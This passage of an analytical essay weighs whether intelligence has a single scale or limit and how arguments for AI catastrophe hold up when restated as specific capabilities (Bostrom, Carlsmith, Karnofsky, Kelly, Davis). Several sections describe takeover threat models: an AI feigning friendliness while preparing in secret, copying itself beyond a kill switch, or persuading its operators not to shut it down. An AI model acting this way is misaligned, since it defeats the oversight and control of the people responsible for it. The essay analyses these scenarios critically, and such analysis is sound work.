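4. Unlimited power: a machine that is intelligent enough can do whatever it wants.

Growth without a ceiling need not be dramatic. Felten, in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, points out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest grows exponentially but never makes him suddenly rich. He also considers a machine whose rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. It would eventually pass any level of intelligence, but its progress would be almost linear. Growth can also be explosive and still have a ceiling, as when bacteria in a flask multiply rapidly until the food runs out.

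### Infinity in four years

The best-known route to infinity goes through speed. Chalmers quotes a version from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, when he was 17. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

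2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

The running total in years is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the total gets arbitrarily close to 4 but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years.

Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. The 20th doubling, which makes the machines about a million times as fast as they were at the start, comes two minutes before the four years are up. The 41st would have to take about 57 millionths of a second, and nobody could design, manufacture and install new chips in that time. If each generation of chips took at least a month to make, speed could double at most once a month, which would still be very fast growth but would never reach infinity.

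Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning. The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out is slightly different, because it follows the number of researchers and the price of computing. He counts AI systems as extra computer scientists:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and A is a constant, chosen so that the original community halves the price of computing every four years. A community twice as large halves it in two. Combining the equations gives

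dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the computing power needed to match the human community, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens the time to 4.6 years.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that "infinity is a bit high". He expected a community at least a hundred times the original size, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and most of a century's other inventions in a single year.

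Even that forecast relies on Solomonoff's equations holding almost until they reach infinity. By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, the price of computing has to halve about every two weeks, and the equations reach infinity only six weeks later. Besides, the quantity that becomes infinite is the size of a workforce, and the equations don't describe how intelligent any one machine is.

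### Who took the infinity literally?

Yudkowsky claimed for a time that intelligence has no limit. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), the message announcing his essay, described the essay as an attempt to convey the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In a mailing-list discussion the next year, Ramez Naam suggested that physics should at least set numerical bounds on a superintelligence, and asked how much computing the universe could support. Yudkowsky answered "Infinite" in *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* (1997). He proposed that matter with negative mass might let a machine pack unlimited hardware into a small space. He also argued that relativity makes the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", so superintelligences could fill the universe in no time and "finish before they started".

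This is a literal claim of both infinite computing and nearly unlimited power, which Yudkowsky made at 18 and supported with speculative physics. He now considers everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, so attributing such views to his later work requires other evidence. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) recounts that he doubted infinite progress in a finite time was possible when someone asked him about it after a talk. It adds that Kurzweil derived formulas for such growth in an appendix to his 2005 book, but dismissed the result because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a universe with finite matter and energy.

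Bostrom also once wrote about infinite computing, but only as a thought experiment. When Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence could do with it, Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that it could take control of a millimetre of space in the first second, another in the next half second, and all of infinite space within two seconds. Each interval is half the previous one, as in Yudkowsky's sum, but Bostrom's are in seconds rather than years and add up to two rather than four. The growth equation in Bostrom's book can also reach infinity, but as MIRI reminds Davis, Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene first.

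The word "singularity" has kept the confusion alive, since in mathematics it can mean a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers distinguishes three uses:

- In the loose sense, technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences.
- In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.
- In the moderate sense, machines design better machines, as Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

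Chalmers uses the moderate sense throughout. He illustrates the strict one with machines that each take two years of their own time to design a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years, but by the time speed had grown a millionfold, intelligence would have grown less than sevenfold. Chalmers says that the laws of physics prevent the process from continuing indefinitely, but he thinks it could push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. Vinge comes closer to describing growth without a limit. He expects progress to include "still more intelligent entities" on a "still-shorter time scale", and gives no point at which this must stop.

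Marcus Hutter's "Can Intelligence Explode?", a 2012 response to Chalmers, separates growth in speed from growth in intelligence. If a society of software minds lived in a simulated world, and the computer running it suddenly became a thousand times faster, outsiders would see a thousand years of history pass in one year. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks and conversations would speed up along with their thoughts. An explosion of speed alone could therefore look enormous from outside without making anyone inside cleverer. Intelligence also has a maximum score on the measure that Hutter devised with Legg, so on that measure it could explode only by rising quickly towards the maximum.

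### Could humans already be at the maximum?

Kelly claims on The Technium that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. He points out that temperature and speed have limits, and infers that reason probably has one too. He may well be right, but a limit can be far above what humans can reach. The speed of light, for example, is about 30 million times that of a sprinter.

He then asks a better question: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" If the limit were at or just above the human level, machines could match people but never far surpass them.

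One reason to doubt this is that brains are built from slow parts. In a note that MIRI quotes, Bostrom observes that light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. He adds that the brain's signals give off over a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. These figures show that the brain is far from the physical limits on speed and energy use, but not that anyone knows how to turn faster parts into better thinking.

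Estimates of raw computing power support the same conclusion, but are much less certain. In a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith considers it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ basic operations a second are enough to match what a human brain can do. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would then have the capacity of ten to a hundred thousand brains. Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers.

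The AI researcher Tim Dettmers disagrees. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* quotes his argument that heat and the speed of light will stop chips from improving within a couple of years, leaving computers "very, very far short" of the brain. He considered another hundredfold gain realistic and expected AI models to improve little after that. Models have improved a great deal since he made this prediction, partly because developers can buy more chips and find better ways to train on them even when each chip improves slowly.

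Data centres also aren't limited by skull size or food supply, as brains are. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, although it may need far more power to do the same amount of thinking.

Natural selection favours a better brain only while the gain in surviving offspring outweighs the burden of extra food, dangerous births and long childhoods, so brains could have stopped improving anywhere below the physical limit. In his 1996 announcement, Yudkowsky also advertised Algernon's Law, his name for the principle that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change had been worthwhile, it would probably have evolved already. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a pill can make someone a genius. We can infer little about machines from it, because a change that required too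 much food for our ancestors might only raise an AI company's electricity bill.

MIRI adds that many routes to superintelligence would be hard for evolution to reach, so their absence from nature is weak evidence against them. Kelly's own example of flight supports this. No animal has a propeller, but aircraft with propellers fly faster than any bird. His list of minds that might be superior to ours even begins with one like a human mind, "just faster in answering".

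### The proofs of 2026

Recent mathematics gives more direct evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The organisation behind Lean and a partner endorsed the proof the next day.

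This was the most famous of a series of results. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, a September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, and hundreds of other open questions that OpenAI's systems settled in October.

People evidently had not reached the limit of what anyone can prove. How far the machines surpassed them is harder to judge, because people took part in some of the work. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's assessment that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Navier-Stokes result set off a dispute over how much credit belonged to human mathematicians.

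People may also have been able to find a proof that they hadn't yet found. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's announcement led another mathematician to announce, after more than a decade of work, a human-written proof of under 1,000 pages. If that proof holds up, AI proved the hypothesis only slightly before a person did.

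Alpöge's proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and nobody has read it through, which would take 16 years at ten pages a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But length is poor evidence of superhuman depth, and Alpöge bets that most of the proof is unnecessary. An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is better evidence. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it. People could still understand that argument, even though AI had surpassed them at finding it.

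De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI results fall short. This is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on how high the limit on intelligence is. A machine that could reliably settle questions people can't would have an ability they lack, whether or not it taught them anything.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each attempt. The proofs answer Kelly's question for mathematics, but not for persuasion or political judgement.

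### How much is speed worth?

Even if Kelly were right that no mind could think better than the best human minds, machines might still think faster. Davis objects that speed only saves time. In MIRI's reply, Rob Bensinger calculates that an AI scientist running at a million times human speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

Nobody has unlimited time, so a person cannot make a discovery that would take them 10,000 years. Bensinger therefore has the stronger argument in practice.

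His factor of a million comes from comparing the parts of brains and computers, and no one has built a mind that thinks that much faster than a person. METR finds that today's models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. At ten times human speed, 115 years of thinking would take eleven and a half years.

A fast mind would also have to wait for physical processes. If it ran a million times faster than ours, an hour-long chemical reaction would feel like more than a century. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough required a new particle accelerator, building it might matter more than the speed of thought. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also lists sensing and handling the physical world as a possible bottleneck for fast thinkers.

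MIRI suggests that a person who travelled a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted could perhaps come to dominate that world. The comparison exaggerates how fast an AI could do the same, because the traveller arrives with the machines already built. An AI with only the knowledge would still need mines, factories and people willing to work for it.

Adding minds differs from making one mind faster. *New report* cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move. Solomonoff's possible explanation was that two scientists can share their ideas only through the narrow channel of speech, whereas the parts of one large machine can share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with ten times the capacity to do much more than ten times the science. If he was right, a large AI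 system could avoid much of the waste that holds back a large committee.

### What more intelligence can't do

Solomonoff lists several obstacles to predicting the future. Better models and more computing power would help with some of them, but however clever a machine became, it would still face quantum randomness and forecasts that change what they predict. If a trusted machine announced that a share price would jump tomorrow, traders would buy today and the forecast would be wrong. Solomonoff notes that in some cases no public prediction can be correct.

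In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If errors double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions extends the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence could forecast better than people do and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year.

Other problems are well defined but take too much computation. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys to a code. A computer a million times faster would still need ten million years. A more intelligent attacker might find a mathematical shortcut, but only if one exists.

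These limits refute the claim of unlimited power, but they are less of an obstacle to a machine pursuing a particular result. For example, an attacker who can't guess a key may be able to trick someone into revealing it. The limits also apply to people, so they don't stop a machine from outperforming its human opponents.

### How high does the ceiling have to be?

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous requires only that machines could far surpass humans in abilities that give them power over people, not that intelligence has no limit. A machine far better than any human team at breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it could never improve again. It wouldn't need unlimited power either. MIRI points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful.

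Some versions of the argument don't require any individual mind to be much more intelligent than a person. Solomonoff expected that once someone had trained one human-level machine, copying what it knew to the next would cost very little. He imagined ten thousand copies working on computer science, none of which would have to be cleverer than a person. To rule out danger on the grounds that intelligence has a limit, Kelly would need to show both that human minds are near that limit and that large numbers of fast, cooperating copies could achieve little more than people can.

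## What is the argument for AI risk when it names capabilities instead?

Chalmers restated the intelligence explosion by putting programming ability in the place of intelligence. The argument that AI could be catastrophic survives similar treatment. It then becomes a set of claims about tasks, power, aims and control:

| Premise | What changes if intelligence has many dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and scientific research | Nothing, for any one task. But success at one task becomes weaker evidence of success at the others |
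| 2. Doing those tasks that well is enough to gain power over people, or to keep it when people try to take it back | Nothing, provided the list includes every ability the system would need |
| 3. Some of those systems will pursue aims that people do not share, and will seek power because it helps | Nothing |
| 4. People will not stop all of those systems in time | Nothing |

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose control of their future. None of the premises involves an overall ranking of minds. Kelly accepts something close to the first premise, since he expects AIs to exceed us in many dimensions.

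If intelligence has many dimensions, the conclusion can still be less likely. Suppose that taking power requires four abilities, and that AI has an 80 percent chance of reaching the necessary level in each. If the four always rise together, the chance that AI has all of them is 80 percent. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But if any one of the four would be enough, independence raises the chance to 99.8 percent. Anyone who argues from a list of capabilities therefore has to explain whether a system would need all of them or only some.

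### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book contains such a list. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
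- hacking, for stealing money and computers
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else

The first has "intelligence" in its name, but it is skill at improving AI, much like the skill at designing machines in Good's argument. An AI has any of the six superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A program that could outwit any human hacker would not qualify if the world's security engineers, with their own software, could hold it off.

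Bostrom expects AIs to have very different skill profiles. He thinks an AI strong in a few areas could build the skills it lacked, for example by using its research ability to give itself social skills. MIRI adds that Bostrom would expect such an AI to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps with almost any goal.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually takes over the work of improving itself and acquires the superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and later acts openly, perhaps killing people to remove opposition. The scenario relies heavily on the AI acquiring those missing superpowers, which assumes that skill at AI research brings the other skills with it.

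### Carlsmith's planners

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a lower threshold for capability. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count as one, so Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better doesn't undermine the argument.

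Carlsmith adds two more requirements. The system must make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and its model of the world must be good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, meets the first requirement but not the second, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may meet neither, since it need not be pursuing any objective. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

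His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth in total.
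5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65 percent and all six together about 5 percent. These estimates imply that if the first premise is true, the chance that the other five are all true is about 8 percent. Most of his doubt was therefore about incentives, aims and control rather than what AI would be able to do. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent.

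He uses the word "intelligence", but writes that "very little will rest on the term". He invites anyone who objects to replace it with "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating" and so on. He also gives a version of Felten's reply to Kelly, that houses can be better or worse in many ways but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

The weak point of this argument is the threshold at which capabilities become dangerous. Carlsmith admits that he has never heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and says he has deliberately included some systems that might not be very threatening. He adds that the tasks that bring power can change. Hacking, for example, would bring less power once defenders had equally good AI.

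### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer could do. His argument doesn't require the AI to outperform the best humans at anything.

The danger comes from the number of copies that could run at once. Training such a system would take far more computing than running it, so the computers used for training could afterwards run many copies. Using a colleague's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

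Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they could not physically reach us.

His argument avoids the dispute about scales almost entirely, because anyone can count copies. But the argument depends on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed ten times as much as he assumes, there would be a tenth as many copies. The copies would also share weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one, like those that beat OpenAI Five, might work on all of them. He assumes that the copies would cooperate against people, and leaves the reasons for later posts.

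### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep the word "intelligence" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define it as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", as quoted in Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

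The supplement describes an objective way to score predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If the score were the probability given to the true outcome, an honest forecast would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Claiming to be certain would average 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. Using the natural logarithm of the probability as the score fixes this. The honest forecast then averages −0.50, a forecast of 90 percent averages −0.54, and a forecast of 100 percent gets an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong.

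This gives one number for any fixed set of questions, but it doesn't bring back a single scale of intelligence, because choosing the questions is another way of choosing weights.

The distinction between predicting and steering matters most for the third premise. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict. Good steerers can have opposing goals, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that more data and computing will make an AI's predictions more accurate without making its aims any better. They add that developers have no simple score for whether an AI is steering towards what people want.

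This is a good reason not to expect shared aims to appear automatically, but it doesn't show that developers can't train an AI to have them. "Steering" also covers everything from parking a car to winning a war, so the claim that AI will steer better than humanity is hard to test until someone divides it into tasks.

### Thresholds in practice

AI companies' safety frameworks also treat capabilities separately. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has its own thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. When OpenAI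 released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High for biology and chemistry but not for the other two categories.

Such decisions don't require an overall score, but somebody still has to choose which capabilities to track. OpenAI's April revision removed persuasion from its tracked categories, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Some thresholds also don't depend on the premise about an AI's aims, because the aim can come from a person, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon.

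The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The introduction also describes superintelligence in terms of tasks, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement's more than 70,000 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

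That definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but it comes close to requiring dominance. An AI that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion but poor at many other mental tasks would fall outside it, although Carlsmith would count its capabilities as advanced. A ban that applied the definition literally could therefore miss some dangerous systems.

### Does progress wait for experiments?

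Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies even to a careful list of capabilities. In his essay on The Technium, he argues that an AI could not learn how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to check them against reality. Kelly says AI research also needs data, trial and error.

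In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of Epoch AI, says that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, but many other changes may have been equally important.

Kelly's point is strong against technology research, the superpower that is supposed to give Bostrom's AI new weapons. An AI that needed a new drug or a new kind of factory might have to wait years. MIRI accepts that such delays would make an AI easier to monitor and regulate.

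The point is much weaker against hacking and persuasion. A hacker can often test an idea in seconds by running code, and a persuader learns something from every conversation. Karnofsky's AIs could also start with trades and weapons that already exist. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so he mainly denies that the results would be instant.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Kelly that good predictions require experiments, but see this as a danger. Someone who is building an apparatus may discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and then has to change the plan and get them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can build a superhuman predictor that doesn't also steer. If they are right, the need for experiments would slow AI down but also give people a reason to let it act in the world.

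### What if more ability brings no more power?

Davis made this objection with his example of the elephant and the mouse. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about a comparison that others who warn about AI risk often make, that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. He notes that the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees, and that a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

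A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that people became powerful by getting better at storing and sharing information, not because of general intelligence. This supports Davis's view that a bigger brain isn't enough, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, since computers are very good at storing and copying information.

Naming capabilities answers part of Davis's objection. Carlsmith's first premise covers only tasks that bring significant power, and elephants aren't good at any of them. But this makes the link between ability and power true almost by definition. The uncertainty is now about whether a given level of skill at a task such as hacking brings much power, which may be impossible to know in advance.

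Davis also proposes that builders put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal or even sets off a small grenade. He would have power grids and nuclear weapons run on conventional programs that engineers understand very well. Cold Takes offers a reply for AI that isn't confined to one machine. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could use promises or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or could appear to be doing a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. He concedes that the possibility of a shutdown would make a takeover harder. Davis's switch would work well on a robot but much less well on a program with copies in several countries, so stopping such a program would depend largely on whether people act before the copies spread.

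Davis is also sceptical about the third premise. He argues that an AI that was a master manipulator would need to understand human morality, and he doubts that it would then be difficult to get it to follow that morality. He suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI answers that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them.

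MIRI is right that understanding is not enough, but Davis also proposes giving the system an instruction. His idea looks more practical now than it did in 2014, because language models can usually follow instructions in ordinary English. But the third premise requires only that some systems fail to follow such instructions.

### Can people limit an AI's power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for control in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes them as regarding superintelligence "as incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that what matters is how much power AI has, and that people can limit this power even as AI's capabilities grow. For example, a company can give a program only the permissions it needs and install safeguards that stop it when something goes wrong. They also predict that AI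 won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, persuasion doesn't belong on the list of dangerous capabilities.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of how AI's real-world effects can differ from what its capabilities would suggest. AI has not replaced radiologists, but apparently not because anyone has identified a capability at which they outperform it. He suggests jobs may not be "mere bundles of tasks". He expects most future work to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

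The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view of power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (Dwarkesh Podcast, May 2026), where he points out that "the physicists are not running the world". He thinks people such as Donald Trump are powerful because others accept their authority and cooperate with them, not because they are the best at solving problems. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, rather than a single AI to outthink them.

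A reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Ability may be necessary for power even if the most able people aren't the most powerful. The reader added that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share its memories. Patel's example of Britain supports this point because it suggests that large groups of able minds can become powerful even when their individual members don't.

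The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. She objects that they conclude AI is a normal technology from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. Gradual change gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

The main difficulty with limiting AI's power is that people may not want to. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI in charge of more and more work because it is profitable, and armies might do the same with weapons. An automated firm of the kind Patel describes would not need to seize anything, since customers and investors would give it money voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can withhold power from AI. Whether they will do so when a competitor doesn't depends on economics and politics, and can't be settled by measuring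 intelligence.

People can also take power back. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed a hypothetical AI that gained a large share of the world's wealth by trading shares. One predicted that governments would close the stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them. That might work if everyone could see who the trader was, but would be harder if the AI traded through thousands of separate companies.

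### A hacker with no hands

Suppose an AI is much better than any human at writing and breaking software, and at persuading people, but can't cook a meal or wire a house. This is close to what Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, a term Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. Another AI might be a brilliant cook and electrician but hopeless at software and persuasion. The two could have the same average score, but only the first would be much of a threat.

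The first AI satisfies the capability premise, because hacking and persuasion are both on Carlsmith's list. Each skill would count as one of Bostrom's superpowers only if the AI were better at it than the rest of the world combined.

The premise about power has two parts, gaining it and keeping it, and the AI meets the first more clearly. It could plausibly gain power by stealing money and secrets and by persuading people to do physical work for it. Human leaders also rely on others for physical work. Keeping power would be harder, because the AI would depend on people to run power stations, repair cooling systems and make chips. These workers could threaten to strike, but they would have to organise while the AI tried to dissuade each of them.

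This dependence also affects how bad the outcome could be. If the AI killed everyone, its electricity would soon fail, so it would have a reason to keep people alive, but no similar reason to leave them in charge. The dependence might not last, since the AI could pay or persuade companies to build better robots. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* suggests restricting AI's full autonomy, robots, or the full automation of AI production. The last two restrictions would help people keep their leverage over such an AI.

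The AI's list of skills doesn't show whether it satisfies the premise about aims. If it only answers requests, it doesn't satisfy the premise, though a criminal could still use it. If it makes its own plans and understands how being switched off would affect them, whether it satisfies the premise depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

The AI's skills make the premise about control more plausible. It could hack other computers to copy itself out of reach of Davis's switch, or persuade whoever was responsible for the switch not to press it. A guard who cut the power every night, whatever anyone told him, would be much harder to get around. But he could stop the AI only if he controlled the power to every copy.

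## Did defenders accept the single scale or restate the argument?

People can argue that AI is dangerous without assuming a single scale of intelligence, but some of the most widely read advocates of that view drew one. Critics who object to the scale are therefore often responding to something advocates actually presented.

### The staircase and the schoolchildren

In January 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, published a two-part introduction to superintelligence. The first part, *The AI Revolution* (2015), describes an AI that improves itself from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein and then far beyond. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, repeated its most striking figures, a machine "170,000 times more intelligent" than a human and an IQ of 12,952. These figures are inconsistent, because if IQ were an amount of intelligence,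 a score of 12,952 would make the machine only about 130 times as intelligent as the average person.

The second part of Urban's Wait But Why article places animals and humans on a staircase. Urban writes that a machine two steps above us would be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees. A chimp can't grasp that people built a skyscraper, and Urban thinks we would be equally unable to understand what the machine does, even if it tried to explain. A machine ten steps above us might be climbing four steps every second. He expects superintelligence to be far above the top of the staircase, "or maybe a million times higher".

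Urban is more careful in his text than in his drawing. He repeats Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality, and says a chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model. He attributes the human advantage to "sophisticated cognitive modules" for language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning, which is close to Pinker's view of intelligence as a contraption of gadgets. But if ability comes from modules, a staircase is the wrong picture, because a machine could lack some of our modules while having others of its own.

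Urban also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no problem is hard in itself, only "hard to a certain level of intelligence". The line comes from "Staring into the Singularity", a 1996 essay that Yudkowsky now considers obsolete. Urban's posts brought it to a new audience, and Knowledge at Wharton counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

Some business leaders also talk this way. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. That comparison requires a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has. Musk predicted the same year that AI would probably be smarter than "all humans combined" by 2029. This sounds like a sum of everyone's intelligence, but it could also mean that AI would outperform everyone working together, which requires no sum.

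The most influential recent version of the single scale is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). It plots the computing power used to train OpenAI's models, adjusted for better algorithms, and compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. Aschenbrenner calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed" and admits that GPT-4's abilities are uneven. But he blames most of its failures on fixable handicaps and says that the "raw intelligence" is mostly there.

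Aschenbrenner then expects a further 100,000-fold increase in adjusted computing power to bring another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler. Comparing the sizes of jumps requires a unit of measurement as well as a ranking. If the unit is years of age, for example, the first jump goes from about 4 to 17, and another of the same size would reach 30, around the age of a new PhD, but nothing shows that age is the right unit. A critic in Lawfare treats the high-schooler comparison as the baseline of Aschenbrenner's argument and calls it a "leap of faith".

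Aschenbrenner's central forecast is narrower, though. He considers it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Much of his evidence also concerns particular abilities. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for instance, the best models went from about 5 percent to 50 percent in a year, and later passed 90 percent. The forecast doesn't depend on his comparison of AI models to schoolchildren.

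### Where Kelly's link leads

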